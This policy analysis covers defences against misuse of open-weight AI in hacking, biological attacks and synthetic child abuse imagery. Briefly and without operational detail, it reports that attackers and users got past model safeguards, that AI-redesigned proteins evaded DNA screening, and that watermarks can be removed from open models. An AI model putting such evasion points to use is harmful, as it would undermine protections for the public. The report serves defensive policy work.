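Incident responders and hosting companies would probably provide the most useful reports of an attack that used a downloaded model. Responders see many victims and sometimes recover the attacker's tools. Uren reports that the security firm OALABS obtained the working files of a hacker in Addis Ababa from a server he had used for attacks. The files showed that he had broken into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Both are closed models, yet their safeguards flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. If he had run an open-weight model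 on the same server, the files could still have revealed its use.

Most victims will not have the model's files and can't tell which model, if any, was involved in the attack. A report should therefore not require victims to identify the model. It could describe how the intruder got in, what it did and how fast it moved, and include the model's name or files if anyone finds them. The developer can use the reports before its next release, and other organisations can fix the same weakness now.

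Somebody has to collect such reports and act on them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the US think tank CSIS, proposes a national system for tracking breaches to identify similar attacks and help decide which flaws to repair first. CISA would design it, and a new federally funded research centre would take over the routine data collection. This would fill more of the gap than a stricter deadline for developers, provided that victims report breaches and the centre warns others quickly.

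### Organisations that get the least help

Large banks and technology companies belong to several of these networks, but small firms often belong to none. A small firm may also have nobody to act on a warning that a certain version of its email server is unsafe. Hospitals have their own sharing centre, but many are too short of staff to act on its warnings.

For years the US federal government helped pay for MS-ISAC, a centre that shares warnings about attacks with states, cities and school districts. That funding ended in September 2025, and the centre began charging membership fees. A small town saves money by not joining, but its neighbours then miss any warnings it would have shared.

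Volunteer projects are the main beneficiaries of Akrites, because their backlogs mean that they need help with repairs more than they need another warning.

Poorer countries benefit when automatic updates deliver a shared repair, but they have little part in the arrangements for sharing warnings. The six companies in the developers' agreement are all American or belong to American groups. Sierra Leone is the only low-income country on either list of Paris Call signatories, and the declaration promises it no money. Many poorer countries also have small national response teams, which may have to choose between investigating one attack and warning others about it.

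CSIS wants Congress to pay for work on open-source software, small businesses and critical infrastructure, including local utilities. It also wants large companies to contribute tools, money and experts. Leicht and Phillips-Robins agree that Congress will have to provide money and allow agencies to hire more people. But they think that Congress is unlikely to pass a major AI law in 2026 and that agencies should start without one.

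So far, much of the money for open-source repairs has come from donations, which don't solve the public-good problem because a company that gives nothing gets the same repairs as a donor such as Amazon. A tax or a levy on AI developers would make more of the beneficiaries pay, but a single country would struggle to collect a levy from foreign developers that publish their weights for free.

With $10 million, a government could pay 50 engineers $200,000 each to repair widely used libraries, or give 1,000 clinics $10,000 each. The engineers would protect far more people, including people in other countries, but only if those people install the repairs. The clinics could get more from their money by pooling it to hire a security provider that installs updates and responds to warnings for all of them. Paying for repairs first makes sense for flaws in shared software, but clinics that rarely update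 need the provider.

### Whether warnings can keep up with automated attacks

In this example, 1,000 hospitals have the same weakness, and an attacker's software breaks into ten of them an hour. The first victim notices after six hours, and every other hospital needs one hour to act on a warning. The table shows how many hospitals the attacker breaks into, depending on how long the warning takes to arrive.

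| Time to share the warning | Time until hospitals are protected | Broken into | Spared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost none (automatic) | 7 hours | 70 | 930 |
| 24 hours | 31 hours | 310 | 690 |
| 72 hours | 79 hours | 790 | 210 |
| 4 days | 103 hours | 1,000 | 0 |

In this example, an automatic warning spares most of the hospitals, while one that arrives after four days spares none. California's 15-day reporting deadline and SAFE's deadline of four business days are therefore too slow to stop an attack in progress. The reports are still worth keeping because they can help people find recurring mistakes and prevent the next attack.

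Faster sharing helps less if the other steps are slow. If each hospital needs a day to act, the attacker still gets into 300 of them even with an automatic warning. If the attacker breaks into 100 hospitals an hour, it gets into 700 before the automatic warning takes effect. Noticing the attack can take even longer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spent about two and a half days inside, even though the company had an AI system sorting its alerts.

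Attackers can also make warnings go out of date. A list of an attacker's internet addresses is useless once the attack software switches to new ones, which it can do for each victim. A warning about the flaw the attacker exploits lasts longer, because once defenders fix the flaw, the attacker has to find another way in.

Automatic blocking can cut off legitimate services. If a sharing centre wrongly lists the address of a laboratory that processes blood tests, hundreds of hospitals could lose contact with it within seconds, and an attacker might submit false reports to cause this. Centres can reduce the risk by requiring two independent reports before they recommend an automatic block, and by letting blocks expire after a few hours unless somebody confirms them. Each check takes some time, but much less than waiting for a person to write a report.

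Coordination can therefore keep up with automated attacks only where most of the work is finished before the attack starts. Mozilla blocked the compromised certificates in Firefox within three hours because it already had a direct channel to its users. Most hospitals have no such channel for the rest of their software, and a shared warning comes too late for the first victim. Pat Opet, the security chief of JPMorganChase, wants Akrites to judge its success by how many systems have installed a patch, not how many patches it has published. That would be a better test of coordination than the number of members or warnings, because it would also reflect the hospitals that heard about the flaw but could do nothing about it.

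## Defences against AI-assisted biological attacks

A vaccine or treatment for a new pathogen takes months at best to develop, test, manufacture and get to people. During that time, infected people pass the pathogen on, so a single attack can keep growing after the attacker has stopped. By contrast, Mozilla could protect Firefox users from compromised certificates within three hours because it can change the software on their machines.

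Defences that would be excellent for software may not be good enough against biological attacks. Suppose they stop 99 per cent of attempts. If criminals try to break into the computer systems of 100 hospitals, they will get into about one, and that hospital can rebuild its systems from backups. If 100 groups try to start a pandemic, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

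Biological attacks are also much harder to carry out than cyberattacks. A model can attack a computer directly, but releasing a pathogen takes materials, equipment, practical skill and time, and an attempt can fail at any point. Attempts seem to be very rare. James Diggans, who oversees biosecurity at the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. But Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of safety, because models are improving quickly.

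Defenders can try to keep dangerous materials from an attacker. If that fails, they can detect the outbreak, slow it down and treat people.

| Layer | What it can stop | Main cost | How widely it is in place in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening of DNA orders | An attacker obtaining genetic material | Staff time for checking customers | Many large suppliers do it, mostly voluntarily |
| Disease surveillance | An outbreak growing unnoticed | Sampling and laboratories, every year | Common in rich countries for known diseases, much rarer for unknown ones |
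| Respirators and clean air | Airborne spread, even of an unknown disease | Stockpiles and building work | Common in hospitals, rare in schools and offices |
| Vaccines and treatments | Illness and death | Research, trials and spare factory capacity | Good for some known diseases, absent for many others |

### How much models help novices

Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is weaker evidence of risk than showing that the models provide it.

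Christine Wormuth of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, writes that AI outperforms many PhD-level virologists on questions about technical laboratory skills. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can also take the first steps with some of the specialised software that biologists use, which could make it usable by people without the normal expertise.

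Doing laboratory work is different from answering questions about it. In summer 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

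The trial used closed models from mid-2025. If open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, the best of them are now more capable than the models those novices used. The result is therefore reassuring about earlier models but is weak evidence about one downloaded in December 2026. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b has the same weakness. Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to do as well as possible on biological tasks, and the copy still did worse than its closed o3 model.

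Specialised biological design models are a separate concern. The US Congressional Research Service notes that their designs may not work, and that someone has to make and test them to find out. But CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that few of these models have any safeguards, and that users have already undone some by training a model further. In that case, developers had removed dangerous data from the training data, a safeguard that Tse and colleagues consider one of the more durable kinds.

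Users can also bypass the safeguards on closed models. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a September report in which Anthropic disclosed that working scientists had got around its biological safeguards. Anthropic did not assert that they meant any harm. It could discover this because it runs the models itself.

### Screening DNA orders and customers

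Biologists who need a piece of DNA usually send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it within days. Before making it, a careful supplier runs software that compares the sequence with a database of known pathogen and toxin sequences. If there is a match, staff look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. The supplier also checks customers separately, because a suspicious buyer can place a harmless-looking order.

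*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from the US think tank IFP, compares DNA orders with more than 200 other places to intervene and finds none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA. A DNA order also reveals who is buying and what they want, whereas an order for laboratory glassware reveals very little about the buyer's intentions. Only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, about 33 per cent of them in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the EU.

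Checking sequences is cheap, and free software exists for it. Checking customers costs more because staff have to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer without losing accuracy, so AI helps defenders here. IFP also cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 in avoided harm for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year, which implies a cost of about £60 million a year. The benefit is much less certain than the cost, because it depends on how likely an attack is and how many attacks screening would prevent.

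Even so, many suppliers don't screen, because they would bear the cost while everyone else got most of the benefit. Hospitals don't pay to repair shared software for the same reason. Jason Gammack, whose own company already screens, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that companies that skip the checks can win orders away from those that screen. A legal requirement would extend that cost to his less careful competitors.

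IFP's modelling suggests that screening achieves almost nothing when few suppliers do it, because a determined attacker can find another supplier. The benefit rises quickly once more than 50 to 60 per cent of suppliers screen, and IFP wants to reach 80 per cent by 2030. It also wants 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and 90 per cent of those caught a dangerous order, 28 per cent of all suppliers would still miss it.

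IFP expects deterrence to cover much of this gap. It cites LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had LoJack, because thieves could not tell which ones did. Similarly, an attacker who doesn't know which DNA suppliers screen orders risks an investigation with each purchase. The comparison is weaker for attackers who expect to die or don't fear arrest. Deterrence also has to work more reliably against biological attacks than against car theft, because a single attack could do great harm.

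Records of nucleic acid synthesis orders make deterrence more credible. GEN's June 2026 *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls for suppliers to keep these records so that investigators can trace a threat that got through screening, even if no single order looked alarming.

Benchtop machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory are another gap. Diggans explains in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that a 2023 US executive order encouraged manufacturers to check who buys one. But a machine may change hands or have many users. IFP could not find anyone working full-time on securing these machines.

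New techniques also threaten the strategy. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, says that checking only long sequences is no longer enough by itself, and that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate unless suppliers improve them. Sentinel Bio is therefore starting work on other points of control, such as contract laboratories and live samples, and says it would give screening a lower priority if screening became less reliable.

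### Testing screening software against redesigned proteins

Screening software looks for similarity to known threats, so it may miss a protein that looks different but does the same thing. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry in autumn 2023 that AI could produce such proteins. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this with open-source design software in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). They generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins on a computer and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through screening tools that suppliers use.

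The DNA screening tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed many of the AI-designed variants. One tool caught only about 23 per cent of the variants, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The researchers then worked with the tools' makers on fixes, and most of the makers issued an update.

Reports differ on how well the tools worked after the repair. eWeek gives an average detection rate of 72 per cent, while Science News reports that the tools missed about 3 per cent of variants. The figures probably describe different groups, with the lower miss rate covering only the variants most likely to work. Those variants matter most because a protein that doesn't work is harmless. But the researchers predicted which variants would work without making any of them, so the true miss rate for working proteins is unknown.

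The team handled the discovery much as a security researcher handles a software flaw. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how Horvitz consulted the company's cybersecurity staff, and how the team told suppliers and toolmakers first and published only after the repairs. This coordinated disclosure worked because the flaw was in software. A supplier can update its screening tool overnight, though the update helps only suppliers that screen.

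*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the repaired tools could also recognise redesigned proteins when the DNA came in short pieces. Two of the four tools did so reliably without further changes, down to the shortest orders that new US rules cover. Of the other two, one missed too much and the other raised too many false alarms, but newer versions improved. A separate laboratory study of harmless proteins suggested that current design software may be unable to change a protein enough to escape the repaired tools while keeping it working.

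Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the repaired tools are effective against widely used design software, but they expect detection to get worse as that software improves. Several of them work for companies that make screening tools or sell DNA, which gave them the access they needed to run the test but also an interest in a good result. The long-term solution is to screen a sequence by predicting what it does instead of checking what it resembles. Early efforts exist, but none is ready for use.

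False alarms will remain a problem even with better tools, because malicious orders are so rare. Staff who have cleared hundreds of harmless flagged orders may clear a malicious one by mistake.

### Screening rules in 2026

| Place | Position | Who is covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | National policy of 5 November, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and the suppliers they buy from |
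| United Kingdom | The government has named mandatory screening a priority | Suppliers screen voluntarily for now |
| European Union | The Biotech Act package includes screening | Screening has been largely voluntary and uneven |
| New Zealand | The government has introduced legislation | Depends on the final law |

The US policy is the most detailed. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that laboratories with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software instead of accepting suppliers' assurances. Benchtop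 machines must not run any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Laboratories that break the rules can lose their federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

The federal screening policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals without federal money. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to. A future president could also change the policy, and NIST's part depends on funding. Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the screening requirement to the whole US market. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains that the Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department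 to make suppliers screen both orders and customers.

Certification may also weaken deterrence. IFP warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen orders, because an attacker could then avoid them. But grant holders need to know which suppliers they may buy from. A law covering every supplier would avoid this conflict.

US rules can affect suppliers abroad. IFP describes a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US conditions for market access may spread screening worldwide through economic incentives instead of diplomacy. This works only where suppliers want American customers. Many suppliers in poorer countries have no legal duty to screen, according to *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria,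 Peresson and colleagues, 2026).

The US policy will take about 11 months to come into full force. If the adaptation buffer for biology is as short as the four to seven months estimated for hacking, a dangerous capability demonstrated by a closed model today would be freely available before then. Nobody has measured this buffer as carefully for biology, so it could be longer. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues that screening is not on track to be effective before high-risk models are widely available.

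### Noticing an outbreak early

If an attacker gets past these controls, the first sign may be a few patients with an unusual illness. Doctors report such cases to public health agencies, and laboratories try to identify the cause. This works best when the illness is severe or has unusual symptoms. If it looks like flu at first, hundreds of people may catch it before anyone orders the right test.

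Wastewater monitoring tests samples from sewers or treatment plants for genetic material from pathogens, so it doesn't depend on people going to a doctor. Many countries set up such programmes during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most tests detect particular known diseases. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, can reveal an unknown pathogen, but it costs more and someone has to pick out the pathogen's weak signal among the harmless microbes.

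Responding to an outbreak a few days earlier makes a large difference. If infections double every four days, an outbreak that starts with one person reaches about 1,000 people after 40 days and about 8,000 after 52. An alarm on day 40 instead of day 52 therefore leaves one eighth as many people to trace and treat. But if the laboratory takes ten days to confirm the result and officials take another week to decide what to do, the outbreak grows 19-fold before they act.

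Disease surveillance is least developed where health systems are weakest, and sewer sampling misses homes without sewers. Surveillance is also easy to cut because in most years it finds nothing dramatic. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) lists better surveillance among its priorities, along with attribution, which means working out where a pathogen came from. Attribution can deter some attackers, and police can use it to decide whether to look for a second release.

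### Respirators and clean air

Respirators and clean air can protect people before anyone has identified the disease, so they are the closest biological equivalent to an offline backup. A well-fitted N95 respirator filters out at least 95 per cent of the particles in a standard test. Ventilation, air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light remove or disable pathogens in a room without the occupants having to do anything.

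These measures can stop an outbreak even if they are imperfect. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others on average. The outbreak shrinks once the measures cut transmission by more than 60 per cent, because each person then infects fewer than one other. If respirators cut transmission by 80 per cent among those who wear them, and half the population does, each infected person still infects 1.5 others. If 80 per cent of people wear them, the number falls to 0.9.

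Protecting the workers who keep hospitals, power and food supplies running is a more realistic aim than getting 80 per cent of people to wear a respirator for months, which would be hard. Reusable respirators for 10 million of these workers would cost $300 million at $30 each, plus storage, fitting and replacement filters. Governments could not buy enough protective equipment in 2020 once everyone wanted it, so they have to stockpile the respirators before an attack.

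Cleaning indoor air takes longer because it means changing buildings. In 2023 ASHRAE, the engineering society behind many US ventilation standards, published a standard for controlling airborne infection, but building owners generally don't have to follow it. Cleaner air would also reduce ordinary flu and colds, so a school that pays for it would get some benefit even if no attack ever happens. Neither respirators nor clean air helps much against a disease that spreads through food, water or insects.

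### Vaccines and treatments

In January 2020, Moderna finalised the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The United Kingdom authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 326 days after the genome was published. Nearly all of that time went on testing and manufacturing, so AI that designs vaccines faster would shorten the step that was already quickest. AI could help more by improving trials and factories, but people's immune systems would still take weeks to respond to a dose.

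Governments and vaccine makers have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Meeting that goal would not be enough by itself. An unchecked outbreak that doubled every four days would grow from one case to about 33 million in 100 days. Defenders therefore need surveillance, respirators and clean air to keep an outbreak small until a vaccine arrives.

An authorised vaccine doesn't protect people until they receive it. IFP points out that the COVID-19 rollout was the fastest in history and still left low-income countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage. Some people also refuse vaccines. Funding for preparation is unreliable too. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer used against COVID-19.

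Governments can treat people sooner if they stockpile antibiotics and some antiviral drugs for known threats, though these drugs expire and may not work against a new threat. Building factories in advance and testing vaccines for whole families of viruses would save more time, but it costs money every year for a benefit that may never be visible.

### Capabilities that should stay closed

The case for never publishing some models starts from these delays. Published weights stay public permanently, while defences take years to build and reach some countries last. Even good defences leave some risk, and a pandemic could kill millions. If publishing a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people by 2 in 10,000, it would add an expected 2,000 deaths a year. Defences that halved the danger would still leave 1,000 expected deaths a year among people who never agreed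 to the risk. On this view, a developer should keep such a model closed however resilient society becomes, because no realistic level of preparation makes a pandemic tolerable.

The strongest reply is that keeping one model closed only delays the danger. Toner's point about falling costs applies to biology as well as hacking, so somebody will eventually publish an equally capable model or train one privately. A society that relied on secrecy would then face the threat without the respirators, surveillance and factories it needed, and be less prepared for natural pandemics too. Withholding models also hinders defenders. Wittmann and colleagues used open-source design software to find and repair the weakness in screening tools.

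This reply is a good reason to build the defences now, but not to publish a dangerous model before they exist. Delaying publication helps more in biology than in software because so much of the defensive work takes years. An extra year would be long enough for the US screening policy to take full effect, but not to install air-cleaning equipment in all of a country's schools.

A developer can also leave dangerous biological data out of training, as Moonshot did with hacking data, and release a model that is still useful for most other work. Before release, it should have outside experts try to restore the missing ability, since users have done this with a biological model before. If the experts succeed, and the restored model gives novices substantial practical help towards a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, the developer should not publish the weights. The available trials don't show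 that any open-weight model gives that much help, but they are too few and too old to rule this out.

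## Defences against synthetic abuse images and fraud

Offenders have used open-weight models to make sexual images for years, while nobody has yet traced a biological attack to such a model. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions, in August 2022. Open image models therefore have the longest record of harm from open release, and defenders have had more than four years to respond.

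### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed. For its first report on AI, in October 2023, it examined a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-made images in one month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law.

The number of videos has grown fastest since then. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 3,443 AI-made videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The Japan Times gives 1,286 for the first half of 2025, which leaves 2,157 for the second. The table also includes the number of reports, taken from IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The 2024 totals are calculated from the 14 per cent increase given in IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

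| Found by IWF | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports containing realistic AI-made material | 193 | 491 |
| AI-made images and videos | About 7,040 | 8,029 |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 |
| Still images only | About 7,030 | About 4,590 |

The number of still images apparently fell by a third in 2025 and then rose steeply. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Its 2025 figure is slightly lower than the one in the table. The tools did not get worse in 2025, so the fall probably reflects where analysts looked and what they happened to find.

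AI-made material is still a small part of what IWF handles. IWF confirmed 312,030 reports in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so the 491 reports with realistic AI material were about 0.16 per cent of the total. The share was larger among videos, at about 5 per cent of the 63,682 criminal videos counted in IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*. IWF put 65 per cent of the AI-made videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other videos.

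### How much comes from open models

IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate abuse images. These models run offline, so no provider sees the requests. Some dark-web forums ban members who try to use hosted models, because the provider could identify them. Offenders also share LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an image model to depict a particular person or act. Someone can make one on an ordinary computer from a small set of photographs. On one forum in December 2025, IWF's analysts found 202 LoRAs, some trained on pictures of known victims.

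The IWF does not publish a count of images by model, and it would struggle to produce one. Its analysts record an image as AI-made only when the source or the file's metadata indicates it, and offenders can delete the metadata. Many people use "nudify" websites and apps, which make a clothed photograph look like a nude one. Such a service may run an open model on its own servers without its customers knowing. There is therefore good evidence that open models matter among committed offenders on the dark web, but weaker evidence that they matter in cases such as a teenager making a fake picture of a classmate.

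Closed models cause this harm too. Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's Grok to undress others in photographs, including children. The technology writer Mike Masnick (2026) notes that police have since arrested several people for making abuse images with Grok, in some cases because its sister company X reported them. Nobody can file such a report when an offender runs a model on their own computer.

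### Why report counts mislead

Prevalence is how common a harm is, for example the share of children whose pictures somebody has faked in the past year. The number of reports also depends on how many companies look for the harm, how they report it and how many victims come forward. If a company that scanned a tenth of its uploads starts scanning all of them, its reports can rise tenfold even if nothing else changes.

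The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, where American companies report suspected abuse images. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 figure.

| Subject of the reports | Reports in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon's AI services, with no usable details | 1.1 million |
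| Users altering or engaging with an abuse file through AI, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but unclear what kind | More than 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from an uploaded file and a prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse images that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | More than 7,000 |
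| Other uses, such as chat | More than 3,000 |

Only about 0.5 per cent of the 1.5 million reports clearly concerned people who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images. Newspapers had described an earlier version of these figures as a flood of AI-made material. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the reporting form had a single box for "Generative AI", which companies ticked for very different reasons. Amazon, for example, scanned its model training data and reported every apparent match with a known abuse image. None of its 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025 concerned an AI-made image, and many were false matches.

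The CyberTipline can also undercount AI-made material. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-made between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that sent them in had labelled just over 11,000.

Surveys give a better estimate of prevalence because they include people who never report anything. IWF cites a study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol, which found that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. Surveys can still miss cases because a child may not know that a fake exists. Bengio and colleagues conclude that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of such harms remains limited.

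### Matching known images

When somebody uploads a picture, a platform can first check whether it is a known abuse image by computing a hash of it and comparing that with hashes supplied by organisations such as IWF and NCMEC. A cryptographic hash changes if someone alters a single pixel, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which stay similar as long as the picture looks similar.

PDQ, a method that Meta published in 2019, shrinks a picture to a small grey version, measures its broad patterns of light and dark, and records them as 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated pictures differ in an average of about 128 of these digits. Meta suggests treating a difference of 31 or fewer as a match. Resized or compressed copies usually stay within that limit, but heavily cropped ones often exceed it.

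Hash matching checks images against a list of known abuse images, so it misses newly generated ones. If somebody posts one abuse image 1,000 times, platforms can block the other 999 copies after the first report. If they instead generate 1,000 different images and post each one once, hash matching blocks none of them. Adding all 1,000 to the list would not stop the next new image, even if it shows the same victim.

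Loosening the matching limit catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. Amazon deliberately used a loose limit on its training data. That is reasonable for deciding which pictures to exclude from training, but bad for reports that police may have to read. On its photo storage service, by contrast, Amazon has people verify the matches.

### Classifiers for new images

A classifier estimates whether a picture or message belongs to a forbidden category, so it can catch material that nobody has seen before. Open-weight classifiers let a small platform adapt the check to its own rules and check private messages without sending them to another company.

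Meta's Llama Guard 4 handles both text and images. In Meta's own tests it caught 69 per cent of harmful English text and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of harmless text. On cases with a single image, it caught 41 per cent and wrongly flagged 9 per cent. If 10 of every 10,000 uploaded images were harmful, a model with the single-image error rates would catch about four and wrongly flag roughly 900. Meta built Llama Guard to check conversations with chatbots, so a platform should measure the error rates on its own uploads before relying on it.

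OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, published in October 2025, classifies text against a policy that the platform writes and can change without retraining the model. When OpenAI tested it on several policies at once, the larger version classified about 46 per cent of the texts correctly under every policy, slightly more than GPT-5 did. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better. The model only processes text, so it helps with threats, grooming and requests for abuse images, but not with the images themselves.

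A model's output also has to reach a moderator who can act on it. ROOST, a non-profit launched in February 2025 with support from companies including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, provides free software for this. Its tools include a review console for moderators and Osprey, a system for writing detection rules. Osprey came from Discord, and Bluesky has adopted it. It is unclear how many platforms rely on the open classifiers in their daily work.

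Classifiers for abuse images are especially hard to develop because training them usually requires access to illegal pictures, which most developers cannot legally possess. Platforms therefore mostly depend on specialist suppliers, such as the non-profit Thorn, that work with the hotlines. Publishing such a classifier would also help offenders, who could test their images on a private copy until one got through.

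### Removing harmful models from hosting sites

Hosting sites can delete LoRAs made to depict real people. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly women. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times. That May, under pressure from payment companies, the hosting site Civitai banned models of real people. By July, users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

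Deleting a model from a hosting site still deters casual users and stops the site from profiting from it. But the files are small, can be run offline and spread through encrypted networks, so the IWF considers them highly resistant to removal. Hosting sites could achieve more by checking each model before anyone can download it and by sharing hashes of the files they reject, though an uploader could evade hash matching by changing a file slightly.

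Some governments are legislating against the tools themselves. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, which was close to final approval in March 2026, would make it an offence to make, possess or supply an image generator adapted to produce child abuse images. US federal law has no explicit equivalent. Minnesota banned nudification technology more broadly, and xAI sued to block the law. Masnick, who thinks people should shun such apps, considers the law overbroad and clearly unconstitutional. A law limited to tools adapted to produce child abuse images is easier to defend than one that may also cover general image editors.

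### Why watermarks fail when the generator is open

A watermark is a hidden signal in an image that software can detect. The operator of a closed model can add one to every image before the user receives it. Stable Diffusion's original software added a watermark in a separate step, which users could turn off by deleting a line of code. A developer can instead train the model to generate images that already contain the watermark. This kind of watermark is harder to remove, but anyone with the weights can train the model further until the watermark disappears.

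People who want to cause harm are the most likely to remove a watermark, so the absence of one is no evidence that a picture is real. A watermark that is still there can help police recognise that a picture came from a particular service. Watermarks are therefore worth having on hosted services, but a platform can't use them to keep out images from open models.

### The 48-hour rule

Most of these defences sometimes fail, and victims then need a way to get an image removed. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, covers real and AI-made intimate images. Publishing one without consent is punishable by up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and three if it shows a child, according to Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now In Full Effect*.

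Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim must sign the request, identify the image, give contact details and state in good faith that the image is nonconsensual. National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $53,088 per violation.

The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies within the same 48 hours. National Law Review's *What Platforms Need to Know About Compliance* (2026) reports a government lawyer's advice to use hashing for this and share the hashes with other platforms. But if the person who made the fake generates a slightly different one, the victim may have to start again. An image can also spread through a school within those two days.

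The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the duty. The Record reports that the agency sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, before the deadline. The day after, the FTC warned 12 companies that offer nudify tools. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can report a platform that doesn't remove their images in time. By early December the agency had apparently not sued any platform under the Act. It has published no figures on how many requests platforms receive or how quickly they respond, so outsiders can't tell how well the rule works.

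The rule could also lead platforms to remove lawful pictures. A platform risks a large fine if it ignores a valid request, but the Act protects it if it removes something in good faith. Checking requests carefully therefore costs more than just removing the pictures, especially for a small company.

Prosecutors have used the criminal part of the Take It Down Act more. In April 2026, James Strahler, an Ohio man who harassed several women, became the first person convicted under the Act. The Department of Justice said he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received 15 years. Most of that sentence must be for his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children, because the Act's maximum is far lower.

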